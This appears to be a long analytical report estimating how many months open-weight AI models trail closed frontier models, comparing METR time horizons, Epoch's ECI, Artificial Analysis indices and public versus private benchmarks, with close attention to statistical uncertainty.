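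Kimi K2 Thinking's lag can be estimated from the trend in time horizons, starting from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5, the best closed model available when Kimi came out. GPT-5 came out 91 days before Kimi, and its time horizon was 2.4 times as long, which is 1.25 doublings. If time horizons double every 165 days, the lag is 91 + 1.25 × 165 = 297 days, or 9.8 months.

| Doubling time | Fitted to | Kimi's lag, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi's lag, from GPT-5 |
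|---|---|---|---|
| 109 days | old suite, models since 2024 | 8.2 months | 7.5 months |
| 165 days | old suite, models since 2023 | 8.1 months | 9.8 months |
| 196 days | old suite, models since 2019 | 8.1 months | 11.0 months |
| 89 days | new suite, models since 2024 | 8.2 months | 6.6 months |
| 131 days | new suite, models since 2023 | 8.2 months | 8.4 months |
| 207 days | METR's original paper | 8.0 months | 11.5 months |

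The first three rows fit Kimi best because METR tested it on the old suite. Combining Kimi's old-suite horizon with a doubling time from the new suite mixes two sets of tasks. With GPT-5 as the reference, this shortens the lag by about one month using the doubling time for models since 2024, and by a month and a half using the one for models since 2023.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reference, the doubling time hardly matters because its horizon almost equals the open model's. With GPT-5, the estimated lag ranges from 6.6 to 11.5 months, depending on the doubling time. The frontier's pace between those two closed models explains much of that range. The frontier horizon rose from 56 to 138 minutes in 164 days, doubling every 126 days, and at that pace converting from GPT-5 also gives 8.2 months. The 165-day and 196-day trends include earlier years when horizons grew more slowly, so they give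 too early a date for a closed model with a one-hour horizon.

Kimi's point estimate therefore puts it about seven to eight months behind at release, compared with 5.3 months for gpt-oss-120b. Kimi still narrowed the gap on the day it came out. On 5 November, gpt-oss-120b was the best open model METR had measured, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed its score more than eight months earlier. Kimi reduced that first-crossing lag to 6.7 months.

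GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed coding model from OpenAI, came out 13 days after Kimi with a horizon three times as long. Claude Opus 4.5, also closed, followed five days later with a horizon five times as long as Kimi's. Kimi's lag grew by only 18 days, but the ratio of the best closed model's horizon to Kimi's doubled.

### How much the uncertainty allows

METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the old suite runs from 28 to 94 minutes. Kimi had nearly the same horizon on the same tasks, so its interval should be similar. Scaling Claude's interval to Kimi's estimate gives a range of about 29 to 97 minutes. The next table shows the same calculations for both ends of this range, treating the closed models' horizons as exact.

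| Kimi's true horizon | First closed model to reach it | First-crossing lag | From GPT-5, 109 days | From GPT-5, 165 days | From GPT-5, 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 12.5 months | 11.0 months | 15.2 months | 17.5 months |
| 58 minutes | o3 and o4-mini | 6.7 months | 7.5 months | 9.8 months | 11.0 months |
| 97 minutes | Grok 4 | 3.9 months | 4.8 months | 5.7 months | 6.3 months |

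xAI released Grok 4, a closed model, on 9 July 2025. Measured by first crossing, the lag could therefore be anything from four months to a little over a year. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because part of the error cancels when models are compared on the same tasks. METR has also warned against reading too much into such figures, and a main author on its original paper wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

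Kimi was almost certainly behind GPT-5, even though GPT-5's interval of 68 to 281 minutes overlaps Kimi's. METR calculates each interval separately, as if each model had faced a different random sample of tasks, so an overlap is little help in judging which of two models did better on the same tasks. A November 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also supports this ranking. CAISI found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind leading American ones.

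A forum user, louismegatron, charted METR's results on individual tasks of more than an hour and found that beyond a certain length Kimi almost always failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded. The analysis is informal and its closed models are slightly newer than Kimi, but it suggests that the gap on long tasks was not just due to chance in a few runs.

If Kimi's true horizon was shorter than GPT-5's, a closed model had matched it by 7 August 2025, so the lag was at least three months. This minimum depends only on the ranking, so it would hold even if the table's horizons were all double their true values, or all half.

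### The comparison at 80%

METR's 80% time horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking is 12 minutes. Some online discussions give 15 minutes, but that is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's value, and someone may have confused the two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first closed model to reach either figure, so the lag is 8.4 months in both cases. The lag is 11.0 months if counted from o1, the closed model just below Kimi on this measure.

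By first crossing, then, Kimi looks almost two months further behind at 80% than at 50%. Converting from GPT-5 gives the opposite result. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 2.25 times Kimi's, a slightly smaller ratio than at 50%, and with a doubling time of 165 days the lag falls from 9.8 months to 9.3. (Using the same doubling time at both levels is reasonable. The first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a similar trend at 80%, with horizons about five times shorter.)

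The two methods disagree because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon shrank unusually little when METR raised the required success rate from 50% to 80%. It shrank by a factor of 3.7, compared with 4.8 for Kimi and 5.1 for GPT-5. These factors depend on the slope of each model's fitted curve, and METR has reason to doubt that it can measure the slopes well.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March note that explained its fitting error, compares several ways of fitting the curve. METR fitted each version without one family of similar tasks, predicted the results on that family, and repeated this for every family. A version that used the same slope for all models predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. If all models share a slope, the ratio between any two models' time horizons is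 the same at 50% and 80% success, and so is the lag calculated by trend conversion. In that case, the difference between Kimi's lags at the two levels is mostly noise.

The fitting error is a smaller concern. METR found it after publishing Kimi's result. The error made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons, so Kimi's 80% horizon of 12 minutes may be a little too low, but it also affected the closed models in the table. The correction changed 50% horizons least for models in the middle of the range, including Kimi and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

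The lag for gpt-oss-120b is the same at the 50% and 80% success levels. Its 80% horizon of 7 minutes is again longer than o1's and shorter than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. It was released 8.0 months after o1 and 5.3 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

At an 80% success rate, the gap widened much less after Kimi's release than it did at 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, no longer than GPT-5's. The best of the November models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached 32 minutes, which is 2.7 times Kimi's horizon, compared with a ratio of five at 50%. However, Claude Opus 4.5's result was unstable, and its 80% horizon rose to 42 minutes when METR tested it on the larger suite.

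### How few tasks decide the result

Kimi's 58-minute time horizon is at the lower edge of the one-to-four-hour range, where the old suite had only 14 tasks. Only six of those took between two and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* describes most of the six as cybersecurity contests.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an example of how so few tasks can shape a time horizon. In METR's March 2025 results, it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. METR's smooth curve had to fit both results, so it crossed 50% at 59 minutes, despite the higher success rate on slightly longer tasks. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because of the risk of misuse. If that is right, the choice of topics lowered the horizon of the closed model closest to Kimi, and a different set of two-to-four-hour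 tasks would have made Kimi look further behind.

The author adds that Moonshot or DeepSeek could "shoot past" by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, since METR's paper on HCAST describes the tasks. Nothing in Kimi's result suggests that Moonshot did so. But because a lab could train this way, a longer horizon for an open model would not by itself prove that the model had improved at long tasks in general.

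The range from one to four hours covers two doublings and contains 14 tasks, or about seven per doubling, so a model that solved one more of them in every run would lengthen its horizon by roughly 10%. Overall scores give a similar estimate. A commenter on the post puts o3 at 66% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 75%, a difference of about 15 of the 170 tasks. The two models' horizons differ by 1.6 doublings, so each additional task solved corresponds to a horizon about 8% longer.

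If Kimi had solved two more tasks, its horizon would have risen to between 67 and 71 minutes. No closed model in METR's data lies between 58 and 71 minutes, so the first-crossing lag would have stayed at 6.7 months. If Kimi had solved one fewer task, its horizon would have fallen to about 53 minutes, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the lag would have been 8.4 months. The lag from trend conversion changes more evenly, by roughly three weeks per task at a doubling time of 165 days. The real effect varies because tasks carry different weights and a model can solve a task in some runs and fail it in others.

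A few tasks matter even more near the top of the suite. When METR left out the tasks it has made public, about 15% of the newer suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. In the same note, METR calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

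The small number of tasks affects the trend less than it affects a single model's horizon. A METR employee replied to the post that other curve shapes still produce exponential growth in the horizon. Another commenter found a similar trend, with somewhat wider intervals, using a method that assumes no particular shape. Error in a single model's horizon adds more uncertainty to the estimate of Kimi's lag than the possibility that the frontier was not growing exponentially.

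### The open models METR has not measured

Kimi K2 Thinking was still the newest open-weight model on METR's time-horizon tracker in early September 2026. METR had since added closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Z.ai's GLM-5 series, DeepSeek's V4 or Moonshot's three successors to K2 Thinking. The benchmark website NC-Bench dates Kimi K2.5 to 27 January 2026, K2.6 to 20 April and K3 to 16 July. Moonshot released another model, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October.

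The best of these models very likely has a time horizon longer than one hour. scaling01 reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and they do not measure time horizons, but both closed models are much newer than the ones that Kimi K2 Thinking matched.

In early September 2026, the best time horizon for an open model on METR's tracker was still 58 minutes. Closed models had passed that mark on 16 April 2025, 16.6 months earlier. That figure is useful only as an upper bound on the lag, because METR tested no new open models for most of that time.

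louismegatron noted that the newer suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had no results for any Chinese model, and METR did not re-test gpt-oss-120b on it either. Kimi's earlier result can't be converted to the new scale by adding a fixed percentage, because the new tasks changed models' horizons by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by 7%, o3's by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%, while those of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

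METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models. It said that some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to affect the trend. The first reason can't apply to open-weight models, since anyone can download them. The third fits them well, because METR wanted to measure how fast the frontier moves and none of them was on it.

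METR says it has limited capacity to test new releases and gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks from autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. A full test involves about 1,000 runs. These could finish in a day if nothing went wrong, but restarts, task repairs and checks for reward hacking typically stretch the test to at least one to two weeks. METR publishes a horizon once the model is public and it is confident in its estimate, which it says can be long after the work began.

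Before testing an open-weight model, METR has the extra step of finding a reliable provider that retains no data. METR doesn't say that this step stopped it from testing Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4. It also leaves out important closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, the three recent examples it names as missing.

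## General capability indices from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

Comparing open-weight models newer than Kimi K2 Thinking with closed models requires scores other than METR's. The usual substitute is a general capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. These indices cover most major releases, open and closed, and analysts can apply the first-crossing method to them as well as to time horizons. However, most of the tests in an index are not long agentic tasks.

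The two relevant indices are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI and the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

### How the ECI combines its tests

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years because it can't rank early models that score near zero or later ones that score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, links benchmarks through the models tested on more than one. If several models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 can then be placed on the same scale even if they have no test in common. The index had nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and now has 41, according to its *Overview*.

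The calculation comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed to compare students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, Epoch assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

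METR fits the same S-shaped curve but bases a task's difficulty on how long a skilled human needs to complete it. In the ECI, a benchmark is hard if AI models do badly on it, even if its tasks are short.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but their slopes differ. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A hypothetical open model that scored 49% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI would have an ECI of about 145 based on the first score alone and about 140 based on the second. If both tests are equally noisy, the combined estimate is closer to 140, because ARC-AGI separates models more sharply in that range. The data therefore determine how much an agentic test counts, and a test with a shallow slope counts for little.

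The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it refits the whole index when new results arrive, so old scores change. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 139.6 in October 2025 and 142.2 in May 2026, although the model had not changed. Scores from different editions of the index shouldn't be compared.

Agentic tests are a minority of the benchmarks. At launch they included Terminal-Bench, in which a model works at a command line, and OSWorld, in which it operates a desktop computer. Others only require an answer, such as the mathematics problems in FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which both appear in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Cybersecurity is an important part of METR's suite, but the general index has almost no cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The index also can't use METR's time horizons in their usual form, because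 it accepts only scores between 0 and 1.

### Epoch's estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI's first estimate, in late 2024, put open models about a year behind closed ones. It came before the ECI and relied on individual benchmarks. In February 2025, Epoch still reported a wide gap in scores. OpenAI's o1 had beaten Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model of the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Converting gaps like these into months requires knowing when a closed model first reached Phi-4's scores.

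Epoch AI published the first ECI estimate of the gap on 30 October 2025. It plotted the best closed and open scores to date over time and measured how much later open models reached each score. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch's headline gives it as 3 months. At any given time, the best open score was an average of 7 points below the best closed score, with an interval from 0 to 14.

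Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2, for example, had an ECI of 125 against GPT-4's 126, so Epoch treated it as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months. That lag was four times the average. At other points there was no gap, such as when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level by the same standard with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

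On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that open models had trailed closed ones by 4 months and 8 points so far that year. To calculate the gap in months, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the daily lags. Epoch gave a 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the gap in points but none for the gap in months.

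Epoch tested for significance by refitting its index to many random resamples of its benchmark results. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is generous, since an open model could score lower in 94 resamples out of 100 and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. This stricter version is the first-crossing method repeated every day, so six months is the better figure to compare with lags based on METR's horizons.

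Epoch described the gap as slightly larger than in its October estimate, but the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The October interval already included four months. The October average also gives equal weight to every point on the ECI scale, so periods when scores rose quickly count for more than in the May average, which gives equal weight to every day. The October estimate covers almost three years, while the May estimate covers five months.

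Models missing from the index can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%. In October it lacked enough results for gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and said the gap probably looked larger than it was. In May it had no score for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which had come out a month earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has no general ECI score, so the closed frontier in the index may be too low.

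### The lag of individual models

The table applies the first-crossing method to Epoch's May 2026 scores. The last column repeats the lags based on METR's 50% horizons for the models METR tested.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model to reach it | Lag on the ECI | Lag on METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
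| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 and o4-mini | 3.3 months | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | o1 | 8.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | o3 and o4-mini | 6.7 months | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 and o4-mini | 7.5 months | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | not tested |
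| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | not tested |

For two of the three open models with both scores, the general index and the time horizon give exactly the same lag. This is limited evidence that the two measures agree, because only a few closed models moved the frontier between late 2024 and mid-2025, so two fairly different scores can easily match the same closed model. Still, these open models don't look closer to the frontier on the general index than on METR's agentic tasks.

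Kimi K2 Thinking's 6.7-month lag overstates how long open models took to reach about its level on the ECI. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 145.8 in July, 3.3 months after the release of o3 and o4-mini and slightly higher than Kimi's 145.6, so Kimi did not advance the open frontier on this index. METR never tested that Qwen model. Its time horizon may have been close to Kimi's 58 minutes, or its ECI score may have come from tests that don't require an agent.

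A lag averaged over time usually exceeds the lag on release days. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind GPT-5 when it came out in January. By 19 April, no open model in Epoch's table had reached GPT-5's score, and the lag had grown to 8.4 months. Kimi K2.6 cut the lag to 5.0 months the next day, but it had grown to 6.3 months by the end of Epoch's window on 28 May. The first-crossing lags of the models in the table average about seven months over every day of the window, which is longer than the lag at either of the two releases in that period. Epoch got six months from its whole data set.

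A tiny difference in ECI scores can change the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, has an ECI of 149.94, and GPT-5's is fixed at 150. GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.1's level, so the lag was 8.0 months. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.1 points higher, the first closed model to match it would have been Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been 4.6 months.

Epoch's intervals are far wider than that. Kimi K2.6's runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would match GPT-5's and put the lag at 8.4 months. A score at the top would mean no lag, because no closed model in the table had scored that high by 20 April. The interval also overlaps that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later with an ECI of 158.2.

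As with METR's horizons, the ranking is more certain than these overlaps suggest. Most of the recent models in the table have intervals that extend seven or eight points upward but only about three downward, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is about the top of the scale and shifts all their scores together. Epoch's comparison accounts for this by pairing the two models' scores within each resample. But Epoch's relaxed and strict rules still give results two months apart, even after averaging over five months of data, so a lag for a single model can't be precise to the month.

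The measured lag also depends on which date is used for o3. Epoch's table lists o3's publication as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first presented it, and its release as 16 April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking is 6.7 months behind o3 when counting from the release, but 10.5 months behind when counting from December.

### Lag on the Artificial Analysis indices

The tests in Artificial Analysis' best-known index, the Intelligence Index, change between versions, so scores from different versions can't be compared. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis also publishes the Progress Index, which, like the ECI, uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. Each model appears at its best-scoring effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*.

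On 3 December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to calculate lags by first crossing. He counted each lag as ending on the day the open model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
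| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The two oldest figures fit the other measurements. Llama 3.1 405B was released 71 days after GPT-4o, which scored just above it in Epoch's October 2025 data, at 128.4 to 128.1. DeepSeek-R1's 130 days is the time since the release of o1-preview, the closed model just below R1 on METR's time horizons.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how the lag grows between open releases. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December, no open model had done better, so the lag was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, did not change the lag because it scored 323, below Kimi's 337. Meanwhile, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368, which widened the gap in points but not in days.

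The lag is longer for anyone who will use only American open models. On 3 December the best of these, Ergo, matched what Claude Fable 5 had achieved 177 days earlier. The best Chinese open model was therefore almost three months ahead of the best American one.

The 64-day figure also depends on using the date the weights were released. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before anyone could download it, so the lag until people could use the model at all was 52 days. Raschka's date is the right one for measuring when people could run it outside Moonshot's control.

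An earlier calculation shows that the choice of index can change the measured lag. In June 2026, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) applied version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to 324 open models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and kept the 23 that had outscored every earlier open model. Their lag behind closed models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to a record low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The best open model in June, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

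DeepSeek-V3's lag varies widely by measure. It was 9.8 months behind on this index, 6.2 months behind on METR's time horizon, and only 3.4 months behind on Epoch's October 2025 scores, because o1-preview was the first closed model to score above it there. As yaroslavvb warns, the Intelligence Index applies today's hard tests to old models, whose scores bunch together near the bottom of the scale, so their order is unreliable. Indices that link tests from different years, such as the ECI and the Progress Index, should rank models of that age better.

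The record low of 2.2 months is also doubtful. It comes from matching V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from Artificial Analysis instead compared V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. That comparison would put both open models four to five months behind. The speaker said open models have trailed closed ones by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023.

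### What the indices can say about long agentic tasks

A general index is informative about long tasks to the extent that the same models do well at both, and there is some evidence that they do. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. In the May 2026 scores, GPT-5 was 9.2 points above gpt-oss-120b and 4.4 points above Kimi K2 Thinking, so by this rule its time horizon should have been 3.6 times and 1.8 times as long as theirs, respectively. METR's measurements gave ratios of 3.1 and 2.4, a good match for such noisy data. By the same rule, Epoch's average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026 corresponds to a time horizon about three times as long for closed models.

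But the rule can fail badly for individual models. Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5's 150, yet its time horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, compared with 138 for GPT-5. An open model that matches GPT-5 on the ECI therefore also matches Claude Opus 4.5, but on long tasks it may match only GPT-5, or neither.

Two reasonable ways to guess Kimi K2.6's horizon from its ECI give answers that differ by more than a factor of two. Its ECI is 6 points above Kimi K2 Thinking's, which by Epoch's rule would lengthen a 58-minute horizon to about 2.2 hours. But its ECI is also higher than that of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4.8 hours. Only a test on long tasks could show which estimate is closer.

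The underlying difficulty is that one number has to represent several abilities. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to instruments that respond more strongly to some capabilities than to others. In its account, SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, responds strongly to agentic coding and only slightly to mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the ECI by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one. A total can hide large differences between abilities even when the developer didn't aim for them. In Raschka's breakdown of the Intelligence Index in *AA Intelligence Index*, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

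The mix of tests also differs between indices. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index. Three are agentic: Terminal-Bench, GDPval-AA (professional work) and τ³-Banking (customer service at a bank). The rest include science questions and a test of reasoning over long documents. The agentic share is larger than the ECI's was at launch, but most of the score still comes from other abilities. None of the three agentic tests measures how performance changes as tasks get longer.

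Epoch publishes separate versions of the ECI for software engineering and mathematics. The software version uses only the software benchmarks from the general index, and a model needs results on at least two of them. If an open model's software score is well below its general score, the model is probably further behind on coding than the headline lag suggests. However, Epoch rescales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so comparing them can't reveal whether software ability is growing faster than general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026 on Epoch's cyber version, which adds 34 tests. In September, Epoch found a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, so a lag longer than the general average isn't unique to agentic work.

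*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also objects that the spacing of ECI points, like that of IQ points, comes from the statistical model, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability. This is a serious problem for the 8-point gap and for any conversion from points to time horizons. It matters much less for a lag in months measured by first crossing, which uses only the models' ranking and release dates.

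Both of Epoch's ECI-based lags could also be too short. Developers can train for public benchmarks, and Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively and that their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

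## Public and private benchmarks compared across 17 tests

If developers of open-weight models train harder for public benchmarks, their models should look further behind on tests whose questions are secret. Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs a private machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, and his colleagues looked for this effect in 17 sets of benchmark results. Ihle (2026) announced the findings on 28 May. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the closed frontier on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The trend was similar in both groups, with the gap smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and growing since.

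METR's time horizon is one of the eight private tests, and the other seven mostly measure something other than long agentic work. FrontierMath and its hardest tier test mathematics, SimpleBench and the two ARC-AGI sets test reasoning, and FictionLiveBench tests whether a model can follow a very long text. WeirdML comes closest to METR's tasks, since the model has to write working machine-learning code. The 8-to-10-month figure therefore mainly describes private tests in general, and long agentic work contributes only a little to it.

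### How the study counted

For most benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* sets a threshold at every 5% of the score. A gap is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that R1 passed in January 2025, so each of those gaps is 4.3 months. If the same two models produce several gaps on one benchmark, only one counts. Ihle and his colleagues ended up with about 110 gaps, dated each one to the open model's release, and drew one smoothed curve through the gaps on public benchmarks and another through those on private benchmarks.

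These gaps tend to be longer than an open model's lag at release. An open model that improves a lot passes several score thresholds at once, and closed models usually passed the lower ones earliest. A commenter on the study asked why one ARC-AGI-2 data point put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind, when xAI's Grok 4, which had beaten it, was only six and a half months older. Ihle replied that K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind, but a ten-month gap had existed at a lower score until K2.5 closed it. Leaving out that gap would have made the recent data look better than the old.

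So the study's 8 to 10 months can't be compared directly with the lags at release in earlier sections. Its figures are more comparable to Epoch AI's October 2025 average, which also gave weight to every score level.

### METR's horizons under the same rule

For METR, the study uses thresholds in minutes instead of percentages. The table applies the study's rule to METR's original suite at five horizon lengths, chosen here for illustration. The study's own accepted thresholds may differ.

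| Horizon reached | First closed model | First open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 months |
| 25 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 months |
| 30 minutes | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 months |
| 40 minutes | o1 | gpt-oss-120b | 8.0 months |
| 50 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.4 months |

METR's data alone show the same pattern as the study's full set of tests, with the gap reaching a low point at R1 and lengthening afterwards. The last gap is within the 8 to 10 months found on private benchmarks. But the gap is shorter at thresholds just below an open model's own score, at 5.3 months for the 43-minute threshold and 6.7 months for the 57-minute one.

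The last row also shows how much one untested model could affect the gap. METR never tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a July 2025 model that slightly outscored Kimi K2 Thinking on Epoch's general index. If it could have reached 50 minutes, the gap at that level would have been 5.0 months instead of 8.4. But the gap at 40 minutes would have fallen only from 8.0 months to 7.6, so METR's data would still show longer gaps after R1.

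METR had no result for an open model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking when the study came out. Its time horizons therefore give some evidence about the gap up to November 2025 but very little about spring 2026, the period the headline figure covers.

### The public agentic tests

The public group has two tests that resemble agentic work, Terminal-Bench and the code-editing test Aider Polyglot. Neither has the data needed to tell whether open models trail closed ones by less on these tests than on METR's private tasks.

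Different people run the models in different ways. Aider's maintainer accepts results from outside contributors, with settings that vary by model. Terminal-Bench also takes submissions, each for a particular combination of agent program and model, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists only the best combination for each model. The choice of program can easily move a model past a threshold. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.4% with a program called Terminus 2 and 66.3% with Google's own Gemini CLI, so it passes a 70% threshold only with Terminus 2. A model that many people submit also gets more chances at a good combination.

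The same leaderboard gives a minimum lag for one open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.1. It scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.7%. Gemini 3 Pro, released 4.6 months before GLM-5.1, scored higher than GLM-5.1 in both of its scaffolds. GLM-5.1 was at least 4.6 months behind at release, and more if an older closed model could also have scored 58.7%. That lag is consistent with both the public and private ranges in the study, so the claim that public tests understate how far open models trail on agentic tasks remains plausible but unproven.

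### Training on the test and training for it

Ihle and colleagues suggest two reasons why open models do better on public tests. Developers may fail to remove benchmark questions and answers from their training data, so the model has already seen them. Or developers may tune a model to the test by trying many versions and keeping whatever raises the score.

Public agentic benchmarks are easy to train on. Epoch AI describes an earlier version of Terminal-Bench that used 80 of 100 publicly visible tasks, each with a human-verified solution script and automatic checks. The files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for if they want to remove the files from their training data. A developer who ignored the string would have 80 ready-made exercises for reinforcement learning, because the checks can score any attempt automatically.

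However, a developer can train for a benchmark without having its actual tasks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes a market in training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise and receive a score. According to his article *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and companies that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks Chinese developers can keep up on any test for which someone can build a matching environment. He presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed companies do, but considers it naive to attribute their results to that alone.

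Practising on hundreds of terminal tasks may really make a model better at using a terminal, so its higher score isn't false. But it's unclear how far the improvement carries over to work that nobody has turned into a training environment. Private tests offer only partial protection, because a developer who knows their topics can train for those too, and the topics of METR's tasks are public.

There is also no reason to assume memorisation in every case. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 on 18 unpublished GPQA questions and found no sign of it. A test of one model on so few questions is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that leaks in every public benchmark explain the difference between public and private tests.

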